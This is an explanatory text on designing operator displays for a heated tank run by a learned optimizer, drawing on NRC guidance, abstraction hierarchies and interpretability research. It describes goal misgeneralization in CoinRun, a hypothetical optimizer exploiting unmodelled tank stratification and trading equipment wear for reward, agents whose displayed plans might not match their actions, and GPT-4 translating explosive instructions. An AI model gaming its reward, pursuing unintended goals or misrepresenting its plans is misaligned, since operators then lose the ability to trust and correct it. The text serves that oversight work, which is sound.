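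In adaptive automation, the division of work can change, for example when measurements suggest that the operator is overloaded. This could help an operator who is too busy to hand over tasks deliberately, but the operator may not notice the change. The NRC therefore asks that operators get enough warning to block it. According to an NRC research letter, there were relatively few guidelines for dividing functions in such systems or designing their details.

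According to the NRC, operators should generally be able to redirect automation, stop it and take control. The exceptions are for automation that is mandatory or does something people can't do reliably, such as rapidly shutting down a reactor. The tank's cut-out would be a modest example of such an exception.

An operator who lowers the thermostat's setpoint from 45 to 40 °C may find it back at 45 °C a minute later, when a predictive controller updates its plan. The operator has the authority to change the setpoint, but the change doesn't last. Furukawa's model of a robot team includes "negotiation" between the operator and the robots to settle conflicts between their goals or means. The tank needs at least a fixed rule for such conflicts. For example, the operator's value could stay in force until the operator releases it, and a symbol on the setpoint could show that the optimizer cannot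 change it. Without the symbol, a colleague on the next shift might not know why the optimizer had stopped preheating.

### Switching off the optimizer at 45 °C

The display also has to show what takes over when a controller stops. Suppose the tank has reached 45 °C when the operator switches off the optimizer. The optimizer was acting through the thermostat, whose setpoint now returns to 40 °C. The heater can supply up to 110 kW, and users are still drawing 0.5 kg/s.

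| Function | Who holds it while the optimizer is on | Permitted range | When the optimizer goes off at 45 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the target temperature | Optimizer; the operator can override it | 40 to 45 °C, with approval above 42 °C | The operator takes over, starting from 40 °C |
| Set the heater's power | Thermostat, or the operator in manual | 0 to 110 kW | The thermostat cuts the power to zero, then restores 52.25 kW after 6 minutes and 40 seconds |
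| Keep the tank's water level steady | Level controller, or the operator in manual | Supply valve closed to fully open | The level controller raises the inflow from 0.417 to 0.5 kg/s as the tank cools |
| Blend the delivered water | Mixing valve | 40 °C at the outlet | The valve draws more from the tank as it cools |
| Shut off the cold water main | Operator only | Open or closed | No change |
| Stop the heater if the tank overheats | Safety cut-out; nobody can override it | Acts at 60 °C | No change |

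Users notice nothing, but the operator sees the heater stay off for nearly 7 minutes, which could look like a failure to someone who expected the thermostat to carry on as before. Some of the saving is also lost if the price rise is still two and a half minutes away, because the tank uses about 8 MJ of its extra heat while electricity is cheap.

While the tank cools during the handover, its temperature is above the setpoint, so the thermostat's integral term keeps lowering the command even though the heater is already off. Unless the thermostat's designer prevents this, the heater will come back on too late and the tank will fall below 40 °C.

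Other designs behave differently when the operator presses the same switch:

- If the thermostat keeps its last setpoint, the heater runs at 52.25 kW and the tank stays at 45 °C until somebody lowers the setpoint.
- If the heater goes into manual at its last power, and that was 72.25 kW, the tank goes on warming and reaches the cut-out's 60 °C in about 52 minutes.
- If the optimizer was controlling the heater directly and the heater simply shuts down, the tank falls below 40 °C after 6 minutes and 40 seconds, and users then get cooler water.

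A panel could show "optimizer off" in all these cases. The NRC asks designers to explain how a new mode changes what the automation does, how it affects the plant and what the user must now do. For the tank, designers could put a short note beside the switch, visible before the operator presses it, explaining that the target will return to 40 °C, the heater will stay off for about 7 minutes, and the operator will choose the target from then on. The heater's symbol could show a countdown until the power returns, so that the operator can tell if it is late.

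The optimizer sometimes has to stop on its own. If its price feed fails when the tank is at 43 °C, it no longer has a basis for heating further, and nobody could have warned the operator. A cautious design would hold the tank at 43 °C with 52.25 kW and sound an alert. The operator could then let the tank cool to 40 °C, which would take 4 minutes with the heater off, or enter the expected time of the price rise by hand and let the optimizer continue. Waiting ten minutes for this decision costs nothing if wall losses are neglected. An aircraft can't pause like this, so its designers have to decide in advance which settings will stay in effect while the pilot takes over.

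## Placing an optimizer's objective on the plant's hierarchy

A thermostat has one goal, which a display can show as a mark on the temperature scale. The tank's optimizer balances the electricity bill against the temperature of the water users receive and how abruptly the heater changes. A label such as "preheating before a price rise" doesn't show the operator how cool the optimizer may let the water get to lower the bill. To show that, a designer has to split the optimizer's objective into parts and place each one on the plant's hierarchy.

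### A reward for the tank

Suppose that a learned optimizer sets the heater's power directly, once a minute. Its designers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many ways of acting and gradually favours those that earn more reward. For the tank, the reward for each minute, in euros, could be

r = −pQ/60 − 0.05 max(0, 40 − Tᵤ) − 0.0005 (Q − Q₀)²

where p is the price of electricity per kWh, Q the heater's power in kW, Tᵤ the temperature of the delivered water in °C and Q₀ the heater's power a minute earlier. The first term is the cost of electricity. The second is a cold-water penalty of 5 cents a minute for each degree below 40 °C. The third is a smoothing penalty, which discourages rapid changes in the heater's power. The optimizer's objective is the total reward over many hours. The 45 °C maximum is not in the reward, because it is a fixed limit on what the optimizer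 may do.

If electricity costs €0.10 per kWh now and €0.30 later, heating the tank from 40 to 45 °C stores 5.8 kWh for €0.58. The stored heat later replaces electricity that would have cost €1.74, so preheating saves about €1.16.

The smoothing penalty makes one large change in power cost more than several small ones. Raising the power by 20 kW in one step costs €0.20, whereas four steps of 5 kW cost €0.05 in total. Once the price has risen, switching off the heater from 52.25 kW in one step would cost €1.37, more than the preheating saves, so an optimizer that scores well will lower the power gradually.

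The cold-water penalty replaces a temperature requirement with a charge for missing it. Delivering water at 39 °C instead of 40 °C takes 2.09 kW less heat, which saves just over 1 cent a minute at the higher price. A penalty of 5 cents outweighs this saving. If the designers had chosen 1 cent, the optimizer would have scored better by delivering cool water while the price was high. Its score would have kept improving below 39 °C, because the saving and the penalty both grow in proportion to the shortfall. A thermostat's setpoint involves no such trade-off, so an operator used to thermostats would not think to look for one.

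### Finding a level for each term

The tank's model includes only mass and energy among its abstract functions, so it cannot represent a price. Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990), in *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, also include money at this level. They argue that money is conserved like mass and energy, though by convention, because people do not destroy it. The cost of electricity is then a flow of money out of the plant, alongside the flow of energy into it.

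A designer also has to decide whether a term in the objective belongs among the plant's purposes or one level below. Analysts have disagreed about where to put properties such as safety. Naikar and colleagues generally prefer to put the aim at the top and the criterion for measuring it on the second level, although they think it matters more that the model reflects how workers reason. For the tank, the aim is a low electricity bill and the criterion is the euros spent.

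| Term in the reward | Functional purpose | Abstract function | Generalized function | Physical function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of electricity | Low electricity bill | Money spent, energy stored | Heating, storing | Heater, tank |
| Cold-water penalty | Deliver water at 40 °C | Energy balance | Heating, blending | Heater, mixing valve |
| Smoothing penalty | None | None | None | Heater |

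With money included among the abstract functions, the hierarchy links the heater, through storage, to a low electricity bill. A display could mark the extra 5.8 kWh on the energy box and show beside it that this heat cost €0.58 and will replace €1.74 of electricity.

The wording of a criterion also matters. Naikar and colleagues compare two criteria for a household: income must exceed expenses by $500 a week, or expenses must be as low as possible. Under the first, a family can spend freely once it has saved its $500, but under the second it must keep economizing. The tank's operator may think in terms of a budget, while the optimizer's reward always rises as the bill falls. The optimizer may therefore preheat the tank to save a few cents on a day when the operator would have left it alone.

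The display can calculate every term from the price, the heater's power and the delivered temperature, without access to the trained network. If the power jumps to 72.25 kW, for example, electricity costs 12 cents in the first minute, the cold-water penalty is zero and the smoothing penalty is 20 cents. Designers have built displays for conventional optimizers too, such as the MPC Elucidator for predictive controllers. For a learned optimizer, these figures describe the reward its designers used in training, but they don't show whether the trained policy acts to maximize that reward.

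### Where the mapping breaks down

The smoothing penalty applies to the heater but serves none of the purposes in the hierarchy. If demand jumps from 0.5 to 0.69 kg/s, the heater could supply the extra 20 kW at once, but the optimizer adds it in four steps, one a minute. Meanwhile the tank cools by about 0.4 °C and users get slightly cooler water. An operator who follows the links up from the heater will find good reasons to heat faster, but nothing that explains the delay.

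Rasmussen and colleagues observe that people choosing between several means apply criteria about the process of working as well as its product. The smoothing penalty is a criterion about process, so a display should show it beside the heater, as a property of the controller, with a note that the optimizer is limiting the rate of change. The note should also explain why the designers added the penalty. The operator should be cautious about overriding it if they added it to protect the heating element, but nothing in the plant depends on it if they added it to improve training.

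Equipment life is one of the plant's purposes, but the reward has no term for it. Suppose a heating element costs €1,200 to replace and lasts for 1,000 rounds of preheating. Each round uses up €1.20 of the element to save €1.16 on the bill, so the optimizer scores well while the plant loses money. Rasmussen and colleagues point out that the choice of a pump can affect maintenance, power consumption and noise as well as flow. An operator can take such effects into account as they arise, but the reward covers only those its designers included. The display should keep equipment life among the purposes, mark it as one no controller pursues, and count the rounds of preheating so that the operator can weigh the wear against the bill.

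One action can also serve several ends. Suppose the optimizer receives forecasts of price and demand, and that users will draw 1.2 kg/s for 20 minutes just after the price rises. This draw requires 125.4 kW, but the heater can supply only 110 kW. The tank must provide the remaining 15.4 kW, or 18.5 MJ over the 20 minutes, so it must be at 44.4 °C when the peak begins. The price rise alone would justify heating it to 45 °C.

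Dividing the 20.9 MJ between the peak and the price makes little sense, because either alone would justify most of it. The display should highlight both routes, so that nobody cancels the preheating just because the supplier postpones the price rise. It should also show the temperature that each would require on its own, so the operator can see that without the price rise the target drops only from 45 to 44.4 °C. A predictive controller can calculate these temperatures by planning again with a constant price or a constant demand.

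The hardest case is a strategy that relies on physics the analysts left out. The tank's balances treat the water as fully mixed, but in a real tank, cold water entering at the bottom may stay there because it is denser than the hot water above. An optimizer trained on such a tank could learn to switch off the heater and let the cold water push the hot water up to an outlet at the top. At 0.5 kg/s, users would get water at 40 °C for up to 33 minutes, whereas in a mixed tank the temperature would start to fall at once. After 1,000 seconds, the lower half of the tank would be at 15 °C and the optimizer would have avoided buying 14.5 kWh at the higher price. If it replaced that heat when the price returned to €0.10, it would save €2.90, enough to outweigh the smoothing penalty.

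With the thermometer near the top, the energy box would show no heat going in, 52.25 kW coming out and no drop in stored energy. The operator would reasonably suspect the thermometer. When the hot layer runs out, the delivered water will turn cold with little warning.

A display should show the 52.25 kW that the model can't account for, rather than cover it up with a label such as "saving energy". It should treat this discrepancy as a possible fault and save the readings for the analysts. If they find that the water is forming layers, they can divide the storage function into an upper and a lower part, with a thermometer in each. The strategy will then have a place in the hierarchy, and the operator can see how much hot water is left.

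### Laws of nature and people's purposes

The energy balance is a law of nature, but somebody chose the penalty of 5 cents a degree and could change it. The two belong at opposite ends of Rasmussen's scale from causal to intentional domains. An operator can predict a causal system by reasoning up from the equipment, but to predict an intentional one, they have to start from people's purposes and reason down. Rasmussen and colleagues give the example of chess, where the rules limit the possible moves but a player has to judge the opponent's aims to predict the next one.

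An optimizer's preferences have both causal and intentional features. The trained network is causal because it calculates the heater power from its inputs, but nobody could follow the arithmetic while the tank is warming up. In such cases, Rasmussen and colleagues recommend treating highly autonomous systems as intentional, even though these systems obey the laws of nature. They also say that the regularity of computer programs can come from human intentions. To predict an intentional system, people need to know its values, its current inputs and its internal limits. For the tank's optimizer, these are the terms of the reward, the forecasts of price and demand, and the limits of 110 kW and 45 °C, all of which would fit on a display.

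Some evidence suggests that people reason better when they know what a rule is for. Rasmussen and colleagues cite experiments by Wason and Johnson-Laird in which people chose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Typically 13% chose correctly when the rule was about vowels and odd numbers, compared with about 70% when it was about supervisors having to sign bills over $50. This supports describing the reward in terms of hot water and money instead of showing operators the formula. However, the benefit may not extend to a smoothing penalty, because few people have met anything like one, while most have met a rule like the one about bills.

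Treating an optimizer as intentional also has limits. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, top executives probably rely on meetings and even gossip because these are the best ways to learn how other people's values are changing. An operator can't learn an optimizer's values this way and must rely on the display and the designers.

Their account of how goals influence routine work suggests another limit. In familiar situations, they argue, staff follow rules that worked in earlier trial and error, without thinking about the goals those rules served. Similarly, training uses the reward to select a policy, but the finished policy can run without calculating the reward. An operator can therefore predict the heater's power from the reward more reliably on an ordinary winter morning than during a demand pattern that never occurred in training.

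The purposes of the plant's designers matter most here. In Naikar and colleagues' summary of Rasmussen's categories, the automatic controls of a process plant embody the designers' objectives, and the staff must make sure the controls keep working in line with those objectives. The tank's operator can do this only if the display shows the designers' purposes separately from the reward. If the display derived its purposes from the reward, equipment life would disappear from the screen, and the optimizer would appear to be doing everything the designers wanted.

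Wong (1997), in *The Ecological Approach to Interface Design in Intentional Domains*, doubted that an abstraction hierarchy offers much help in an intentional domain. He drew one for an ambulance dispatch centre. Its top level was the goal of sending ambulances to emergencies. The next level held two priorities, to dispatch within three minutes and to disrupt other work as little as possible, followed by the centre's processes, functions and objects. When he imagined a train derailment, he found that the hierarchy gave the dispatcher very little guidance. It described how the centre worked, but the dispatcher needed to know where the ambulances were and what they were doing.

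Wong suggested using a map like an army commander's, which shows rivers and roads as well as lines people have chosen, such as a defence line the enemy must not cross. He wasn't sure he had drawn the hierarchy correctly, since it had a few general entries where it might have needed a separate entry for each of the centre's 42 ambulances. He did not build a display, so his conclusion rests on his own attempt to use one diagram.

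His map nevertheless suits the heated tank. The temperature scale and the energy box are the terrain, and people have imposed the 45 °C maximum, the cold-water penalty and the coming price rise on it. The display should draw these three in a different style from the physical quantities, for the same reason that it should distinguish the 45 °C maximum from the boiling point. The tank is also easier to show than a dispatch centre because it has one main outside event, the price.

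### A machine that picks combinations

A food-packing machine offers a practical precedent for showing operators how an optimizer's settings lead to its results. A multihead weigher divides a product among many weighing hoppers, or heads, then calculates which combination of batches comes closest to the weight required for a packet, up to 180 times a minute. Operators adjust the vibrating feeders that fill the heads, while the machine chooses the combinations. If the feeders are poorly adjusted, the machine has no good combinations to choose from.

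In *Ecological Interface to Enhance User Performance in Adjusting Computer-Controlled Multihead Weigher*, Horiguchi, Asakura and colleagues (2007) worked with an expert operator to draw the machine's hierarchy. The machine's purposes were efficient and accurate weighing. Two variables lay between these purposes and the feeders: the average number of heads in a combination and how much the batches varied in weight from head to head. Experts took both variables into account, but the control panel didn't show them.

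The new panel plots these variables against each other. A dot shows the machine's current state, and a rectangle marks the area where it should perform well. Two pairs of buttons change several feeder settings together, one pair moving the dot roughly sideways and the other roughly up and down. Because the machine responds slowly, the panel also estimates which way the dot will move.

Twelve people of varying skill adjusted the weigher for a 10 g product, once with each panel. Six used the old panel first and six the new one. Horiguchi and colleagues then measured 100 weighing cycles. With the new panel, the average product weight was closer to 10 g, people finished adjusting the machine in fewer cycles, and results varied less from person to person. Less skilled operators also reported a lower workload.

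The study had only twelve participants, however, and Horiguchi and colleagues report no significance tests. One person took 2,302 cycles with the old panel, almost 13 minutes at the machine's top speed, and a single result like that can greatly shift an average of twelve. Five people used a real weigher and seven used a simulator. Four of the seven researchers worked for Ishida, the machine's manufacturer.

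Some skilled operators disliked the new panel because it turned their work into steering a dot. The dot could also jump when the weigher selected a different combination. The panel shows how the feeders affect the quality of the choices, but not why the weigher makes a particular choice. Horiguchi and colleagues considered these unexplained jumps the most important problem to solve next.

An optimizer's target for the tank temperature could jump in the same way. If a new forecast no longer includes the price rise when the tank is at 43 °C, the target marker might drop from 45 to 40 °C in a second. The display should leave a faint marker at 45 °C for a few minutes and label the change with the forecast that caused it.

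### A hierarchy with code at the bottom

The tank's optimizer acts on water and heat, but many newer AI systems act mainly on software. *From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026) proposes an ecological display for AI agents built on large language models. These agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks, so their users specify outcomes and limits instead of individual steps. The paper's hierarchy describes the agent's own operations.

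| Level | The heated tank | Simões-Marques's AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Water at 40 °C, a low electricity bill | What the user intends |
| Abstract function | Mass, energy and money | Planning and causal models |
| Generalized function | Heating, storing, blending | Tools, software interfaces and actions |
| Physical function | Heater, tank, valves | No such level |
| Physical form | Size and position of the equipment | Data flows and code |

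The display would show how the agent has divided the user's goal into subgoals, instead of showing a progress bar. At what Simões-Marques calls semantic checkpoints, a person would have to approve the subgoals before the agent acted on them. The display would also show how certain the agent is and which alternatives it rejected. For the tank, it could show that the optimizer considered waiting and buying the same 5.8 kWh at €0.30.

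Simões-Marques expects these features to show early when an agent drifts from its user's intent. He bases this on other people's research and on cases from cybersecurity and healthcare, and has not built or tested the display. Constant requests for approval could also add to the burden of supervising agents, which he warns is already tiring.

His proposal has a more basic problem. If the tank's optimizer had a hierarchy like this, an operator who followed its links down from "low electricity bill" would reach a price feed and some code without passing the heater or the water. The operator would still need the plant's hierarchy to find out what the code was doing to the tank.

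The abstract function level also loses its main advantage. The energy balance can expose a false reading because energy is conserved, but planning obeys no comparable law. If an agent's display shows a sensible plan while the agent is doing something else, the hierarchy has no balance that would expose the mismatch. An operator who approves "preheat to 45 °C" can check on the energy box whether the heat arrives. To give an agent's supervisor a similar check, a designer would have to find quantities the agent can't misreport, such as money leaving an account or files changed on a server the agent doesn't control.

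## Working out what a learned controller is pursuing

The energy box shows whether the tank is preheating, but not what the extra heat is for. A display designer who wants to show the learned optimizer's goal could take it from the reward its developers wrote, from the outcomes predicted by its own estimates or a model of the plant, or from whichever goal best explains its behaviour. In a predictive controller these should be similar, because it calculates its objective every time it plans. Training does not ensure this, and in one published case all three differ.

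### A coin, a wall and a direction

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play it. The program earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the program still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

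They call this goal misgeneralization. Outside its training conditions, the program keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. A program that has lost its skills gets stuck or behaves at random, which is easier to notice. Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly written reward, such as the tank's reward with no term for equipment life. The CoinRun reward was correct, and the program scored poorly on it.

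Like many learned controllers, the program had two networks. The "actor" chose the moves, and the "critic" estimated the total reward still to come. Training used these estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An actor seeking the place where the critic's estimates were highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The actor instead kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

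| Source of the goal | In CoinRun | A possible equivalent on the heated tank |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Get the coin | Low bill, water at 40 °C |
| Critic's estimates | Be at the end wall | Have the tank at 45 °C at 17:00 |
| Behaviour | Move right | Raise the heater's power at 16:40 |

The tank's version could arise if the price of electricity rose at 17:00 on every day of the optimizer's training. Preheating before a price rise and preheating at 16:40 would then earn the same reward, so training could not separate them. Suppose the supplier later changes the tariff so that the price falls from €0.30 to €0.10 at 17:00. An optimizer that goes by the clock will still heat the tank smoothly and keep the users' water hot, and nothing on the energy box will look wrong. But it will buy 5.8 kWh at €0.30 that would soon have cost €0.10, losing €1.16 instead of saving that amount as before.

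More varied training helps. In CoinRun, the problem shrank greatly when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. But variety may not always be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that the standard method of randomizing the training environment still produced goal misgeneralization in small grid worlds. That method maximizes the average score, so a mistake that costs €1.16 on one day in 500 costs less than a quarter of a cent a day on average. The paper's alternative minimizes the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's score and the best possible score in the same conditions. The full €1.16 then counts, however rare the day is. Regret-based training methods were more robust, although they did not find the ideal policy in every case.

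Langosco and colleagues infer goals from behaviour by calculating how probable the observed behaviour would be under each candidate goal. In a simple grid world, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a misgeneralizing policy was pursuing some goal, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had only memorized a route. They warn that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that it is hard to decide how plausible each goal is before observing the behaviour.

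Several goals can also fit the same behaviour. When electricity costs €0.30, an optimizer with any cold-water penalty above 1.05 cents supplies the tank's users at 40 °C, so an operator who has only seen ordinary prices cannot tell a penalty of 2 cents from one of 5 cents. If electricity cost more than €0.57, the optimizer with the 2-cent penalty would start delivering cooler water, and the operator could see the difference.

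### When an outcome counts as intended

Behaviour is more informative if somebody changes the situation on purpose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention by asking what an agent, meaning a person or machine that chooses actions, would have done if its action made no difference to an outcome. Let a be the action taken, a′ an alternative and O a set of outcomes. The agent intends to affect O if

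E[u(a)] ≤ max E[u(a′, with O as it would be under a)]

where u is the agent's utility, E is the expected value given what the agent is unsure of, and the maximum covers a chosen set of alternatives. In words, once the outcomes in O are secure, some alternative is at least as good as a. No smaller set of outcomes may be enough, which keeps side effects out.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition. In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would not light the fire, so getting the money is something he intends. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

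Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in how the earlier paper defines the intention to bring about a particular outcome. Their example is a video recommender that scores whenever the user keeps watching. It does best when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't cause. Under the earlier definition, the program intends the user to watch only when the user has fallen asleep. The new definition reverses this, so that an agent can intend only what it believes it can influence.

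An optimizer that really does maximize the tank's reward would pass and fail as follows when it preheats for a price rise.

| Outcome of preheating | If it were certain anyway | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| €1.16 saved on electricity | The optimizer would hold the tank at 40 °C | Yes |
| 20.9 MJ of extra heat in the tank | The optimizer would leave the heater at 52.25 kW | Yes, as a means to the saving |
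| One more round of wear on the heating element | The optimizer would still preheat | No |

What a controller intends can depend on which alternative its choice is compared with. Suppose again that a price rise justifies heating the tank to 45 °C and a peak in demand justifies 44.4 °C. Compared with holding the tank at 40 °C, the optimizer intends both the saving and hot water during the peak, because it would preheat for either one alone. Compared with stopping at 44.4 °C, it intends only the saving, since the peak is covered in both cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point with the example of someone choosing between two jobs with equal pay, who intends to earn the money if the alternative is no job, but not if it is the other job. They accept that intentions depend on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right. A display that gives a reason for preheating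 should therefore also name the alternative, for example "45 °C instead of 44.4 °C: cheaper electricity".

These definitions need the agent's utility, which nobody can read from a trained network, so Ward and colleagues add a version that uses only behaviour. It fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. In CoinRun, the original program ran to the end of the level even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the run. A program trained with coins in many places stopped running to the end when it had a coin in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

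The behavioural version matches the original only for an agent that responds optimally to every change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. The observer's model of cause and effect must also match the agent's. A network trained on one tariff may satisfy neither condition. Ward and colleagues add that checking every possible set of outcomes is infeasible.

### Flattening the price forecast

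For the tank, engineers can use a simpler test. They can copy the trained policy, give the copy the same temperature, demand and recent history as the real controller, and replace the forecast price rise with a flat price of €0.10. If the heater's power goes back to 52.25 kW, the forecast price rise explains the preheating, but if it stays at 72.25 kW, something else does.

Changing one input at a time can show what else the controller is pursuing. The table shows three policies, each of which preheats for a single reason, at 16:40 on an afternoon when both a price rise and a peak in demand are approaching.

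| Change to the inputs | Preheats for price rises | Preheats for peaks in demand | Preheats by the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.25 kW | 72.25 kW | 72.25 kW |
| Flat price | 52.25 kW | 72.25 kW | 72.25 kW |
| Level demand | 72.25 kW | 52.25 kW | 72.25 kW |
| Clock set to 11:40 | 72.25 kW | 72.25 kW | 52.25 kW |

A policy that preheats for either a price rise or a peak would stay at 72.25 kW in every row. Its power would drop only if the engineers flattened both forecasts together, so they also need to try combinations.

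This test changes the controller's input, whereas the formal definition depends on what the controller would do if an outcome were guaranteed. The two agree for an optimizer that pursues a low bill, because with a flat price it costs no more to wait than to preheat. They can disagree for other optimizers. If price rises always came just before evening peaks in training, a policy might use the price as a sign that users will soon need more hot water. Flattening the price would stop the preheating, which would suggest that the policy aims to save money. But if a second heater were certain to cover the peak, and the policy could register this, it would stop preheating even with the price rise still in the forecast. Under the formal definition, this policy intends to supply hot water, even though it responds to the price.

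A copy of the network is enough to compute the policy's next command, but predicting what the heater will do over the next twenty minutes also requires a simulator, because each command changes the temperature that the policy receives a minute later. A simulator that treats a layered tank as fully mixed would give the wrong sequence of commands. If the original readings came from a drifting thermometer, every rerun would start from the same error.

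The altered inputs must also be realistic. If the optimizer was never trained on a flat price, its response to one may be a poor guide to what it does on ordinary days. Engineers could use a forecast from a real day with a flat price, or move the price rise two hours later instead of removing it.

Ward and colleagues had a related problem with the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. The added sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognize what the instructions were for, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. A flattened forecast could similarly affect more than the price if, say, the optimizer had learned to treat a flat line as a broken price feed.

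### What the controller expects to happen

Reruns take time, and an operator may want to know at once what the controller predicts will follow from an action. Its critic estimates only the total reward. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that the predicted events cannot in general be recovered from such a total. In their proof, an agent can take an upper or a lower route, each of which leads to a reward of 2. The estimate at the start is 2 either way, so it cannot show which route the agent predicts it will take.

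Their solution is to record the expected events during training, in what they call a belief map. For each state s and action a, the map H lists how often the agent expects to visit every later combination of state and action. After each step, training updates it by

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

where s′ is the next state, a* is the action with the highest estimate there, α sets the speed of learning and γ is the discount on later events. The term 1(s, a) marks the current state and action. This is the usual rule for learning the estimates themselves, with the mark in place of the reward. If the program stores its estimates in a table and both start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up gives exactly the critic's total.

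For the tank, a map for raising the power to 72.25 kW might show about three and a half minutes at each degree from 40 to 45 °C at the low price, then a return through the same temperatures at the high price. Comparing this map with the supplier's current forecast could help an operator spot an optimizer that still predicts a price rise at 17:00 because the price always rose then in training.

Yau and colleagues found something similar in blackjack. A program with too little training data stopped taking cards too early because, as its belief map showed, it overestimated the chance of going over 21. Simulating the game forward would not have revealed this mistake, because it would have shown what was actually likely to happen.

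They tested the method on blackjack, balancing a pole and driving a simulated taxi. With neural networks, the maps no longer match the estimates exactly, although the maps still seemed informative. The method works best when there are few enough states to list and draw. They warn that a wrong account of an agent's intentions could lead people to take unnecessary or harmful corrective action.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, add the timing. Their method takes a finished policy and learns from experience what to expect one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, up to a chosen limit. The prediction can be part of the reward or the probability of an event, such as the tank dropping below 40 °C. It can also cover actions that the policy did not choose, which lets people ask why it preferred one action to another.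 For the tank, with the price due to rise in 20 minutes and the optimizer changing the power in steps of 5 kW, the answer for the next hour would be roughly this:

| Part of the reward | Preheat | Hold at 40 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity before the price rise | −€2.32 | −€1.74 |
| Electricity after the price rise | −€8.71 | −€10.45 |
| Cold-water penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothing penalty | −€0.20 | 0 |
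| Total | −€11.23 | −€12.19 |

The totals show only that preheating is €0.96 better, while the rows also show when the optimizer predicts higher or lower costs. However, a one-hour limit may be too short. Ruggeri and colleagues give a formula for how much a limit can leave out. If the optimizer discounts later rewards by 1% a minute, a one-hour limit can omit up to 55% of the largest possible total. The limit would have to be more than seven and a half hours to reduce that to 1%.

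*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets people ask for such explanations in plain language. A language model interprets the question, selects a tool and describes the result. Some tools show which measurements most influenced an action, and others split the expected reward by component and over time. The system can also write and simulate alternatives, so an operator could ask what would happen if the heater stayed at 52.25 kW for half an hour, if the optimizer were more cautious, or if a simple on-off controller replaced it. Unlike a belief map, this approach needs a simulator but no change to the controller's training.

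They tested the system on a simulation of four connected water tanks, in which a learned controller sets two pumps to keep the lower tanks at their target levels. The system matched questions to the right tool 96.7% of the time. This figure measures whether it understood the question, not whether its explanation was correct or would help an operator decide whether to intervene. An operator reading a fluent paragraph about saving money might also not realize that the calculation behind it used the designers' reward, which the trained policy may not be pursuing.

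Kim and colleagues write that reinforcement learning is spreading to process control and energy systems. The tests described here used games and simulations, so they do not show what operators see on their screens in working plants or cooling systems with learned controllers.

### Labelling the source of a goal

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) argues that people generally look for explanations in terms of an agent's goals, desires or rewards. A display that shows a goal will therefore seem to answer the operator's question, wherever the goal came from. The cases above seem to support labelling every displayed goal as declared, predicted or inferred, although none of these works proposes it.

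| Label | What the tank's display might show | Why it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Low bill, water at 40 °C (designers' reward) | Training may have produced a different goal |
| Predicted | 45 °C by 17:00, then lower power; saves €0.96 | The estimates may reflect old conditions, or the simulator may be inaccurate |
| Inferred | Responds to the price forecast and not to the clock (40 reruns last night) | The reruns may have missed the conditions that matter today |

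The labels are most useful when the goals do not match. After a tariff change, the declared goal of the optimizer that acts on the time of day would still be a low bill. A simulation with the new prices would predict a loss of €1.16, and reruns would show that the power rises at 16:40 regardless of price. The operator should then hold the tank at 40 °C and call the designers. A display with the single line "preheating to save money" would give the operator no reason to do either.

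A goal inferred from reruns applies only to the policy that was tested. If engineers retrain the network, the display should remove the goal label until they have repeated the test.

### Controllers made of understandable parts

In *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) argue that people can struggle to reconstruct an AI system's reasoning even with explanations, and that explanations alone do not change a job that consists of watching and approving. They propose replacing one large system with many small ones, called interpretable primitives. Each primitive works autonomously on a task that people can easily understand, while a person sets the strategy and priorities and decides which primitives to use.

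A good primitive has a clear purpose, works in a way that people can follow and check, and is neither too broad nor too detailed. To find candidates, an analyst breaks the existing work down into goals, tasks and subtasks, and rates the smallest subtasks on these criteria. If a subtask scores badly, the analyst tries the next level up. In railway traffic control, "select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor candidate because it combines several actions and trade-offs. "Identify the trains that a disruption will affect at a given place and time" is a better one because people can name its inputs and rule.

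For the heated tank, the task "run the tank as cheaply as possible" would fail in the same way as the rerouting task. "Heat the tank to 45 °C by 17:00" would work well, and its only inputs are the temperature, the demand and the deadline. At 16:40, the required heating power is 69.7 kW, which is 52.25 kW for the users plus 20.9 MJ spread over twenty minutes. An operator can check this figure by hand even if a trained network produced it, and a network that had learned the wrong goal would soon miss the target temperature. The operator would decide whether preheating was worth the wear on the heating element, so equipment life would no longer depend on a term in the reward function.

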